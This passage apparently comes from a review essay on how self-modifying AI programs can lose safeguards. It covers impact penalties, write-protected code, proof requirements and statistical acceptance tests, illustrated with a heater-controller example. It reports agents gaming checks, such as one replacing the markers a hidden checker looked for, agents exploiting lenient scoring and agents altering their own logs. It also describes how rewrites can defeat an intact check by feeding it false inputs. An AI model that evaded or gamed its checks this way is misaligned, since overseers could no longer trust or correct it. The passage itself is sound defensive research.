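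*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in office work with email, calendars and support tickets. It counts any change that the user did not authorise as a side effect. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% had side effects, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed when it should have asked. An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to predict harm. But it would not flag the deletion of the age check by a program with permission to edit its own controller, because that edit is authorised.

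An impact penalty also depends on reliably identifying what an action changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents that damaged or leaked files and concluded that neither agents nor users can reliably recognise what a command will do to the file system.

The closest descendant of AUP is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces the Q-values with scores from several smaller models, each covering a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative. Using these scores removes the need to learn how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal.

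They also adjust the weight λ automatically after each action:

new λ = λ + η·(loss − target)

The loss records how bad the outcome was, the target is the average loss that the designers will tolerate, and η controls the size of each adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, provided the cautious alternative is always safe and the scores can tell the other actions apart from it. In a text adventure game with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player, the results were as follows:

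| Setting | Avoidable ethical violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty removed about 40% of the violations without lowering the reward, while a strict one lowered it by more than a quarter. With this method, designers set a target they can understand instead of guessing the weight. But Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and the heater example illustrates the problem. Without the age check, the controller does something harmful on 0.01% of commands. With a target of 5%, the average adjustment to λ is negative, so the weight would drift down until the penalty had no effect. A target below 0.01% would avoid this, but the method would still detect the harm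 only after it had happened.

Other work penalises particular outcomes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models as they searched for loopholes in sets of rules, and varied the penalties for listed events, such as account suspension, from zero to 20 times their original size. It reports that penalties narrowed or slowed the search but did not change what the models were optimising.

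Other penalties apply to changes in code, which are closer to self-modification. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trained models to repair programs using a reward for both working code and a small edit distance, which measures how much text the model changed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes an instruction that requires an agent to justify each part of its edit before submitting it, and to remove any part it cannot justify.

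Both methods discourage a program from changing a safeguard while working on something unrelated. They offer less protection when deleting the safeguard itself improves performance. The shorter heater program differs from the original by only a few lines, so an edit-distance penalty would be lower for it than for a safer speed-up that rewrote fifty lines. An agent that had to justify removing the age check could truthfully say that the removal saves 2 ms on every command.

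## Code the program is not allowed to change

A self-modifying program cannot delete a safeguard that it has no permission to edit. Designers who use isolation keep the safeguards, along with the scoring code and acceptance test used to judge rewrites, where the program has no write access, and make every action pass through them. Isolation can protect a safeguard even if the program does not recognise its purpose.

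### How isolation works

The simplest protection is to keep the heater's age check in read-only storage, where the program can read it but not change it. A rewrite of the rest of the controller could still send commands straight to the heater without calling the check, which would leave the room unprotected.

A stronger design runs the check in a separate process, or on a separate machine, and gives that process the only connection to the heater. The controller sends a request, and that process checks the reading's age before it switches the heater on. A rewritten controller that skipped the request could not heat the room, so it would fail its tests.

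The acceptance test needs the same separation. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), approval must stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also protect logs and permissions, so that a new version cannot grant itself wider access than its parent had.

Designers can list either the protected files or the editable ones. Listing the editable ones is safer, because any file they forget stays protected. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built this way. Before testing an edit, a protected "kernel" checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, that all of them are editable, and that every protected file is still identical byte for byte.

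People can also approve changes individually. Ganesan's kernel holds an edit for human review if it raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This catches suspiciously large gains, but deleting the age check would raise the score only modestly. *HarnessX* (2026) lets designers require approval for changes above a chosen level of risk, although its experiments did not use the option. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI never applies automatically extracted memories or skills without approval, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes its project notes directly and leaves them open to inspection.

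Finally, designers can keep earlier versions and restore one if something goes wrong. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that restoring the code is not enough if indexes, dependencies or settings still match the newer version. By the time someone notices the fault, the program may also have made many useful changes that the older version lacks.

### What current systems protect

In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues consider building safety principles into a self-improving system from the start, but they see difficulty in giving the system an incentive to keep those principles. They suggest exploring "an unmodifiable part of the system" that could evaluate the rest and halt it. They did not build this part, but they ran every agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit and recorded which version each one came from.

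*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has far fewer limits. The agent can rewrite all of its own code while it is running, including the code that does the rewriting. Of 100 attempts to improve at mathematics, 4 ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged its own improvement module. On a number puzzle, it also changed its log output and removed code it treated as redundant. Yin and colleagues recommend a sandbox and clear rules on what the agent may change.

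*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) set firmer boundaries around coding agents. The table compares these two designs with Ganesan's system and *Hyperagents*.

| System | The program can change | The program cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* | Prompts, tools, memory, error handling, its own logging and its editing procedure | Evaluator, task data, language model, number of rounds |
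| *Infinity Machine* | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and its editing procedure | Scoring code, hidden test data, archive, budget |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | Prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls execution and recovery | Verifier, run records, model settings |
| *Ouroboros* | Prompts, tools and most core code | Emergency stop, spending limit, and governance files unless the owner allows it |

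An agent in *Hyperagents* could delete its own error-logging code, but the researchers separately logged every prompt, tool call and code change. Ganesan's kernel also records tool calls itself rather than relying on the agent's report.

A program can still improve under these limits. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the success rate on 89 programming tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. The study had no unrestricted version for comparison, so it does not show how much the limits reduced the gain.

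Ouroboros has the longest record in real use. By August 2026, an agent called Hope had run for 161 days and accumulated 1,085 changes to its own code. A separate supervisor reads the emergency stop command before the agent handles any message. A panel of language models reviews each change, and the system cancels the change if its text alters during the review.

The panel recently blocked 63.5% of changes, so its review is more than a formality. But that figure does not measure how many of the blocked changes threatened a safeguard, or how many of the accepted ones did. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can miss the same problems as the agent. A reviewer that did not consider that a sensor might be disconnected would approve the shorter heater program for the same reason the agent proposed it.

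### A measured acceptance test

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measured the effect of a protected acceptance test. In his simulation, a program screens alerts about a lender's customers and flags those that meet a legal rule, such as one about who owns a company. The regulator then reinterprets the rule so that fewer cases qualify, and the program has to adapt. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the others, so they see the false alarms but very few of the missed cases.

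The protected test accepted a change only if it clearly reduced errors on past cases (relabelled under the new rule) and made no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. It accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the accepted changes increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

Akhtyamov then replaced this test with one that accepted any change with fewer visible errors. The program adopted 309 changes that increased the true number of errors, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed almost 80% on average, and false alarms had fallen because it had largely stopped flagging cases.

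This is close to losing an unrecognised safeguard, since the weaker test could detect very few of the missed cases. The improvement came from what the stronger test measured, and isolation only prevents the program from replacing that test with the weaker one. A random search, rather than a language model, chose changes from a fixed set that included the correct ones, so the result may not carry over to a more inventive editor.

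### Safeguards that nobody listed

A list of protected parts includes only what someone recognised as essential. Suppose the heater's designers protect the off switch and the maximum temperature but leave the age check in the main control loop, where the program can still delete it. Listing the files that the program may edit does not help, because the list would have to include the control loop, which the designers want the program to speed up. To protect the check, someone would first have to know that it matters and move it out of the loop.

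Freezing more of the code would protect more unknown safeguards but also block more improvements. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, most of the gain came from tools, memory and the code that controls execution and recovery. Recovery code is also likely to contain safeguards that rarely run.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) discusses the same problem for lists of permitted actions. A company that sells control software cannot list every action in advance, because its customers choose their agents' tools. The paper describes a system that refuses unknown actions, which brings each gap in the list to the operator's attention. This works when a missing rule leads to an unfamiliar action. But a heater program without its age check still only sets the heater, which is a permitted action, so the system would not refuse it.

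### An intact check with changed inputs

Suppose the designers do recognise the age check and give it a protected process of its own. The program can still edit the code that supplies the check with information:

```
# protected process, the only one connected to the heater
on request(target, reading, time):
    if now() - time > MAX_AGE:
        refuse()
    else:
        set_heater(target, reading)

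# editable controller, original version
reading, time = sensor.last_measurement()
request(target, reading, time)

# editable controller, after a rewrite
reading = stored_reading
request(target, reading, now())
```

The original controller sends the time when the sensor took its measurement. The new version saves a little work by using a stored copy of the reading and sending the current time. While the sensor works, the two times are almost the same, so ordinary tests show only that the new version is faster.

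Suppose the sensor loses its connection at 14:00, when the room is at 17 °C. At 15:00 the original controller would send a time of 14:00, so the check would calculate an age of 3,600 seconds and would not turn the heater on. The new controller sends 15:00, so the check calculates an age of zero and turns the heater on.

A comparison of the protected files would show nothing wrong. The check still runs on every command and still takes 2 ms. The only visible difference is that it used to refuse about 100 of the million commands it checked each year and now refuses none. An operator could easily conclude that the sensor had become more reliable.

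Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly left its hidden checker intact but replaced the markers that the checker searched for. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new filter that shortens a program's output and removes the error report that a check relies on. They recommend developing each part separately and then testing the combination, because changes that work individually can fail when combined.

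A safeguard may also depend on which language model the agent uses. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that switching to another provider's model can change what an agent refuses to do, even if every protected file stays the same. Ouroboros therefore treats switching models as a configuration change that people can audit.

For the heater, the designers could have the protected process read the sensor directly and use its own clock. The program could then no longer supply the wrong time, but the protected area would have to include the sensor software and the clock as well as the check. If they leave that code editable, they can disconnect the sensor from time to time and confirm that the heater stops.

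### The cost of freezing code

Isolation also blocks useful changes to the parts it protects. Suppose MAX_AGE is 60 seconds and the household installs a new sensor that sends a reading every five minutes. The check now accepts each reading for only its first minute, so it refuses 80% of commands. The program might work out a better limit, but it isn't allowed to set it. Any rewrite that makes readings look newer now also raises the score considerably, so a badly set check makes the timestamp failure more likely.

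Akhtyamov's simulation shows that a frozen acceptance test can block correct changes. When the test's past cases still had labels from the old rule, it rejected every proposal, because a correct adaptation looked like a mistake. Someone had to write the new rule into the test. Even with the right labels, its 0.5% limit on spoiled answers blocked the correct change in half the runs at the most severe level of one type of rule change.

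Protected code can contain faults. In Ganesan's system, a fault in the kernel kept the records of the first 16 runs out of the agent's memory until the operator fixed it. Agents also exploited lenient scoring code four times. In two of these cases, the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. A program can therefore help repair code it is not allowed to edit, if someone reads its reports.

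Freezing code limits performance more in some systems than in others. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on Gödel Agent, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 64.2% to 90.6%. They attribute the gains across their tests mainly to the agent using more powerful models. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agents change the method for choosing which version to build on. Starting from random choice, the agents developed methods that led to an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.532 for the fixed, hand-written method. The difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that freezing this method held the system back.

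Human approval takes time. Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself in 161 days, or about 9 a day. If a person spent half an hour on each, checking one agent's edits would take nearly five hours a day.

### Whether imposed limits last

Yudkowsky's argument that a feature lasts only if the system's own goals support it is also an objection to isolation. A limit imposed from outside lacks that support. If the system does not share the limit's purpose, the limit is only an obstacle to its goals, and the system becomes more likely to find a way around it as its abilities grow. The designers must then anticipate every gap in the protection, whereas a system that shared the purpose would help close the gaps they missed.

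Ganesan argues that a program that edits itself needs containment that "does not rely on the model's cooperation". Isolation meets this requirement. A file permission works the same way whatever the program's goals are, and Lenat's small protected layer in Eurisko did not depend on the program's heuristics rating it highly.

This reply holds only while the system's abilities are limited. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety of the Darwin Gödel Machine partly to the limits of current models, and warn in *Hyperagents* that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems improve. *Mendel Gödel Machine* ran its agents without network access and with read-only access to the host computer's files. The paper calls for a new review of these boundaries before anyone uses such agents in other settings.

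Write protection works well against direct deletion by a program that fails to recognise a safeguard, because the program is not trying to defeat it. But Yudkowsky's point still partly applies, because the program keeps searching for higher-scoring versions of the code around the check. The rewrite that changed the timestamps disabled the age check by accident. A program that represented what the timestamp was for, and gave that purpose some weight, would have a reason to keep sending the right one. Designers who cannot count on this need to protect the result as well as the check, for example by requiring proof that no rewrite lets the heater act on an old reading.

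## Proving that a rewrite keeps a safeguard

A proof can protect what a safeguard achieves, even if the code that achieves it changes. Designers specify a property that must always hold, and the acceptance test rejects any rewrite without a proof that it preserves this property. For the heater, the property could be that no command is based on a reading older than 5 seconds.

### Invariants and induction

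An invariant is a statement that stays true for as long as a system runs. The standard way to prove one is by induction, showing that the statement holds at the start and that every step the system can take preserves it. For a self-modifying program, those steps include rewrites as well as ordinary commands.

The obvious invariant for the heater is

H: No command so far has acted on a reading older than 5 seconds.

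H holds before the first command, but it is too weak for an inductive proof. Deleting the age check leaves H true, because a rewrite does not itself switch on the heater. The violation comes with a later command, and H contains nothing about the code that will carry out that command. The proof therefore needs a second statement:

C: The installed program never sets the heater from a reading older than 5 seconds.

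H and C together give a complete proof:

1. At the start, no command has run, so H holds. The original program contains the check, so C holds.
2. When a command runs, C guarantees that it does not act on an old reading, so H still holds. The code has not changed, so C holds too.
3. When a rewrite replaces the program, past commands stay as they were, so H holds. C holds only if the new program also satisfies it.

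The third step creates a proof obligation, which is a statement that someone or something must prove before the rewrite can go ahead. Here the obligation is that the reading is at most 5 seconds old whenever the new program reaches the line that sets the heater. The left side below is what the program has established by that point:

```
with the check:     NOT (age > 5)   implies   age ≤ 5    true for every reading
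without the check:  nothing         implies   age ≤ 5    false if age = 3,600
```

The original program reaches the line only when `age > 5` is false, so the proof takes one step. The shorter program reaches it with any reading, including one from an hour ago. Its obligation is false, so it has no valid proof and the acceptance test rejects the deletion. This holds even though only 1 in 10,000 readings is out of date, because the obligation covers every possible reading.

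The same requirement blocks the rewrite that left a protected check intact but sent it the current time instead of the time of measurement. Because C concerns the true age of the reading, a proof for that rewrite would have to show that the two times are always close, which is false when the sensor loses its connection.

Working out a proof can also expose small faults. The two lines above ignore the delay between the check and the heater's response. A command takes up to 20 ms, so a reading that is exactly 5 seconds old at the check could be 5.02 seconds old when the heater switches on. A full proof would succeed only if the code used a slightly lower limit, such as 4.98 seconds.

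Every such proof depends on assumptions about the outside world. Suppose the designers add the assumption that the sensor delivers a new reading every second. The age is then never more than 1 second, so the second obligation becomes true and the proof system accepts the deletion. The proof is valid, but the program has lost its protection because the assumptions don't allow for the sensor disconnecting.

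### A lost property that nobody stated

Suppose the original controller also records each refusal, so that the household knows to repair the sensor:

```
on each command:
    reading = latest_sensor_reading()
    if age(reading) > 5:
        write_alarm_log(reading)      # a rewrite deletes this line
        refuse()
    else:
        set_heater(target, reading)
```

Without the marked line, the program still rejects old readings, so C holds and the proof is as short as before. The rewrite saves a little time and storage, and it passes the acceptance test. The next time the sensor loses its connection, the heater stays off and no alarm appears, so in winter the pipes may freeze before anyone finds out why the heater is off.

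The designers could add a third invariant requiring every refusal to leave an entry in the alarm log. A later rewrite could satisfy it while keeping the log in temporary memory, which empties whenever the controller restarts. A controller that refused every command would also satisfy C, so the designers still need a score that rewards heating the room.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-modifying program that requires proofs is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with one program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher tries out pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. A rewrite can change almost anything, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the machine's goal. It cannot change a few hardware parts, such as the clock.

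Before it runs a rewrite, the machine must prove that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

where u is its utility function, typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The right side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A rewrite that meets the condition is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, as well as better than the present program.

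The machine derives its proofs from axioms about its hardware, its initial code, the rewards and costs of events, the behaviour of its environment, and its goal. Schmidhuber proves that its rewrites are optimal, but only relative to u and only if the axioms are consistent. If the axioms state that the heater's sensor never disconnects, deleting the age check is provably better, because it saves time and does no harm. If the axioms allow for disconnections, the outcome depends on whether u counts overheating, as it does for the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model.

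The proof requirement may make some deletions easier to justify than other changes. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only needs to determine which option is better, not calculate the exact value of a rewrite. His example of an easy proof is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine. A deletion that saves time is the same kind of gain, provided the axioms do not include the purpose of the deleted part.

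He also offers a relaxed version of the machine, which accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse. That version could drop a check that takes no time if u gave the check no value.

The machine can remove the requirement for proof, which is itself a safeguard. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. It may also change its goal, but only after proving that the new goal is better according to the old one.

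By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even if the improvement is real. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the design but keeps rewrites based on test results. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain that formal proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems because the evidence about their performance is noisy, so they use statistical certificates instead.

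### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, is a way to prove that a program obeys a stated rule, without having to prove that it is the best possible program. Someone who wants to run other people's software publishes a safety policy, such as a rule against reading memory outside a certain region. The supplier sends each program with a proof that it follows the policy. A small checker tests the proof against the code that arrived, and the program runs only if the proof is valid.

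The recipient does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it, and the checker will reject the program. If the proof does match, the altered program still obeys the policy.

In a rewrite loop, the language model that proposes changes would be the supplier and the acceptance test would be the recipient. Checking a proof is mechanical and usually fast, even when finding it is very hard. The model could find its proof by any method, including trial and error, and would not need to understand why old readings are dangerous. This arrangement can therefore protect a safeguard whose purpose the program does not represent. The designers have to understand that purpose well enough to write C, and they have to keep C and the checker where the program cannot edit them.

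The arrangement also blocks safe rewrites that lack a proof. Suppose the program developed a neural network that recognised a failing sensor from the pattern of its readings, before the connection broke. The network might protect the room better than the age check does, but proving that it never misses an old reading would probably be infeasible. The designers could allow the network only as an addition to the check.

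### The Löbian obstacle

Proofs become more difficult when a program has to approve a successor that will make further decisions by itself. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that they called the Löbian obstacle. It arises in five steps, for a program and a successor that both use a proof system S:

1. The program may install the successor only after proving in S that the successor will act safely.
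2. It cannot list the successor's future actions in advance. If it could, it would gain little from a successor that reasons better.
3. It does know the rule that the successor will follow, which is to act only after proving in S that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that these actions will be safe, it needs the principle that if S proves an action safe, the action is safe.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks this principle. If S can prove "if S proves A, then A", then S can already prove A.

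The program can therefore rely on the principle only for actions that it could prove safe without it. For example, if S could prove that all its theorems are true, it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would prove S consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same proof system as the machine and reports that it has proved a certain action safe. The machine knows that the assistant follows the system's rules correctly, but it cannot act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The same problem applies to the machine's own reasoning. It might have a short proof that a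 longer proof of safety exists, but it cannot act on the short proof, and the longer one would take too long to write out.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle, but each has a drawback. An early idea was for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor. A strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, but each version can then prove less than the one before.

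Another idea is to treat "S proves that the action is safe" as sufficient permission to act. Weaver shows that this solves the assistant's case but not others. For instance, a machine may prove that S has a separate safety proof for each of the successor's actions, but be unable to conclude that all the actions are safe.

His own solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, meaning one with a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and if the original axioms are true, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But the system has to give up the general rule that assertible statements are true, so the machine must treat a proof that a statement is assertible as enough to act on, even without a proof of the statement itself.

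Some later work changes the logic itself. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the usual logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science depend, run into the same obstacle. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid this obstacle. Limiting the length of proofs is not enough by itself, because a form of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this form to show that if a program cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will both find the proof and cooperate.

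In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that two kinds of expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The first kind chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision. The second kind chooses one action at a time, and the proof assumes that its separate decisions already fit together, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

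These results offer little protection for the heater's check. Both proofs assume that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it computes that behaviour. This leaves out savings in computing time, which are the reason an agent might delete the check. An agent might also make a change without strictly preferring it.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for a program whose designers regularly renew their approval, but it does not guarantee that a safeguard will last indefinitely.

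The heater can avoid most of the problem because its acceptance test checks the proof for each rewrite line by line, as Weaver's machine has to do for its assistant. The designers supply the trust in S and do not have to derive it within S. A rewrite could install a faster proof checker if it came with a proof that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. But the program could not in general justify a checker with stronger axioms, so its proof system would become stronger only when people changed it.

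### What the undecidability results rule out

Two papers from 2026 prove that no algorithm can judge every possible self-modification correctly. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a property P of a program's behaviour, such as safety. Φ(x) is the program that x becomes after one step of self-modification. By his theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether

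x has P if and only if Φ(x) has P

The theorem has three main conditions. The behaviour of Φ(x) must depend only on what x does, not on how x is written. A program that never produces output must lack P both before and after the step. At least one program must have P before the step and lose it afterwards.

The proof uses Rice's theorem from 1953. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to the property "keeps its status with respect to P" because a program without output has it and a program that loses P does not.

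This rules out a universal predictor, but Gumbau Mezquita goes further, arguing that no algorithm can decide whether a program will be safe after its next change, even if the program is known to be safe now. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

His own example contradicts this. In it, P means that a program gives an answer for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that answers at most one input. Any program that has P now will therefore lose it at the next step, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The undecidable part of the original question is whether the program has P now. Some other modification steps may be impossible to predict even for a program known to be safe, but the theorem does not prove this for all of them.

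A rewrite loop that demands proofs falls outside the theorem altogether. Its step is

Φ(x) = the proposed program, if it comes with a valid proof of P; otherwise x

If the first program has P and the proof system is reliable, every later program has P too. No safe program can become unsafe in this loop, so the theorem's third condition fails. The loop only has to check the proof supplied with each new program, and it can reject any program that comes without one, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

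Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting a system to certain kinds of change can avoid the theorem, but he considers proof-carrying code only a partial remedy because recertification is not guaranteed to be correct in general. But a checker can be guaranteed correct if its logic is reliable and its code applies that logic properly. The remaining risks are errors in the checker, the assumptions and the statement of P.

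He also proves that if a test checks a finite set of inputs and accepts every program that behaves correctly on them, every version in an endless series can pass while misbehaving on other inputs. But a proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof of C does for every reading.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show more directly that a strict acceptance test must reject some improvements. They call a test sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. They prove that no test can be both, by constructing a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for.

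For the heater, such a program would drop the age check if the test accepted it, but keep the check and run faster if the test rejected it. A sound test therefore rejects the program and misses a real improvement. Making the test random does not help, because the result also covers tests that err up to a third of the time. The proof still allows a test that is sound but too strict, which is usually acceptable when protecting a safeguard.

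### Proofs for agents in 2026

One of the main objections to this approach used to be that proofs took too much work to write. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, so the objection is much weaker for ordinary code. Several projects apply computer-checked proofs to agents that extend or modify themselves, but they differ in what they prove.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe the most extensive of these, a system from Amazon for running language-model agents. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also state and check proofs. An agent can turn a procedure it has worked out into a new Lean program and use that program as a tool. The program's type, a description that Lean checks automatically, lists the permissions it requires. The developers have proved several properties of L3M's own code, and a change that breaks one of these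 properties does not compile. They also list what each proof leaves open:

| Proved property | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's own folders | The proof covers the text of the path, and L3M checks links to other places only as it runs |
| A new agent never starts with more authority than its parent | A human can grant more authority later |
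| A program that an agent adds uses only permitted operations | The proof covers operations that the program names directly, and relies on part of Lean working correctly |
| L3M can restore a recorded file edit to its earlier contents | The storage system must return the data it received |

These properties limit what an agent can reach, which is useful however the agent changes, but they do not prove that it uses its permissions well. In the heater example, a similar guarantee could stop a new tool from controlling the heater without permission. The main controller already has permission, so it could drop the age check without breaking the guarantee.

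*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a process that rechecks a fixed set of safety invariants at each release. A computer has checked the central property, that actions cannot bypass the system's controls, but only on a model of the system. A proof about a model applies to the running program only if the two match, and a rewrite can change the program without changing the model. L3M's proofs are stronger in this respect because they cover checks in the code that runs.

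Agents that write proofs do not necessarily prove anything about their own rewrites. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents change their own tools and methods to prove more theorems. Lean checks each proof, and the agents cannot edit that check, so they cannot inflate their scores with false proofs. But a rewrite that removed a limit on running time from an agent's own code could still succeed, as long as the agent kept proving theorems.

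Most self-improving agents have no proof requirement. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) contrasts the Gödel machine with newer systems that improve their benchmark results by editing code "without proof obligations". Proof is also difficult for retrained models, because proving that a model still refuses harmful requests would require an exact definition of a harmful request, and no one has a definition that covers ordinary language.

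### The specification gap

Even a perfect proof writer needs to know which properties to prove. The specification is the full list of properties and assumptions that the proofs use, and the specification gap is the difference between that list and what people want. The heater's designers can write C only because they know that a sensor can become disconnected. If they didn't know this, an AI could prove thousands of other facts about the controller and still delete the check.

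The household wants the room at the right temperature, and C covers only part of that because it concerns only the age of a reading. If the sensor falls out of a window, it may send a fresh, accurate reading of the cold air outside every second. The controller would then satisfy C while overheating the room.

A series of approved rewrites can widen the gap. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the acceptance test can calculate but lowers the true score. Proofs have the same weakness when the specification is incomplete. Two successive rewrites can both preserve C, even though the first loses the alarm log and the second loses the protection for the relay.

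AI could help write specifications as well as proofs. A language model might read the original controller and suggest the invariant that every refusal leaves an entry in the log. It might equally suggest that every log entry begins with the word "Warning", or that no command takes less than 15 ms. Someone would have to decide which features are safeguards and which are incidental, and a model without information about why a feature existed could easily misclassify it.

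Designers could instead require a proof that the new program behaves exactly like the old one, apart from differences they have approved. A rewrite that deleted the age check would then be rejected even if nobody had written C, because the two programs respond differently to an old reading. The program could still find faster ways to do the same calculations, but it would need approval for every change in behaviour, including useful ones.

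Such a proof also needs a definition of behaviour. The compiler that deleted a password wipe followed a rule that researchers had proved correct, but their definition of behaviour left out what remained in memory. Similarly, a proof that compared only the commands sent to the heater would still allow a rewrite to delete the alarm log.

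## Testing each rewrite, and how small errors add up

Most self-modifying programs don't require a proof before accepting a rewrite, so they rely on tests that use the results of trial runs. Such a test can accept a harmful rewrite or reject a good one. Its false acceptance rate is the share of harmful rewrites it accepts, and its true positive rate is the share of good rewrites it accepts. A test that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero, but the program would never improve.

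### How small chances add up

Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of removing a safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites removes one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

After 5,000 rewrites the chance is over 99%. A program that adopted one rewrite an hour would get there in seven months.

The total chance of losing a safeguard stays small if the chance at each rewrite falls quickly enough. If it is 0.01/n² at rewrite n, the first rewrite has a 1% chance of removing a safeguard, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%. The total stays below 1.65% however many rewrites follow, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.645. But by the 1,000th rewrite the chance has to be 1 in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that a test errs so rarely, someone would have to try it on about 300 million harmful rewrites without a mistake.

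Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A heater test with no old readings would accept the deletion of the age check the first time anyone proposed it, so the check would last only until then.

### A budget for errors

Wu and colleagues apply the idea of a falling error rate in their Statistical Gödel Machines. Designers choose the greatest acceptable chance, such as 5%, of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. The program may try out candidate changes freely, but it must then choose one and test it on fresh data. Test number k is allowed an error chance of 5%/[k(k+1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 5% in total for an endless series.

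In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds. When a quick trial on eight tasks decided each change, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one harmful change. Adding a confirmation test prevented this in every run and raised the final share of tasks solved from 75.8% to 77.7%, but took about nine times as many evaluations. The confirmation test's error limit shrank over successive tests, but a fixed 5% limit worked just as well, so the benefit came from the extra evidence. When the tasks required greater accuracy, the quick trial made no errors, and confirmation only added evaluations.

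A shrinking limit also makes the test reject more good changes. In a separate calculation, the test accepted a modest improvement 28.7% of the time with a 5% limit, but 4.6% of the time with the smaller limit for the tenth test.

The budget covers mistakes about the score, but the shorter heater program really does score better, because it is 2 ms faster. More careful measurement therefore makes the test more likely to accept it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their accounting cannot fix a badly specified objective and does not limit rare catastrophic losses. To protect a safeguard, the acceptance test has to check whether a rewrite is safe as well as whether it scores better.

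### An impossibility theorem for classifiers

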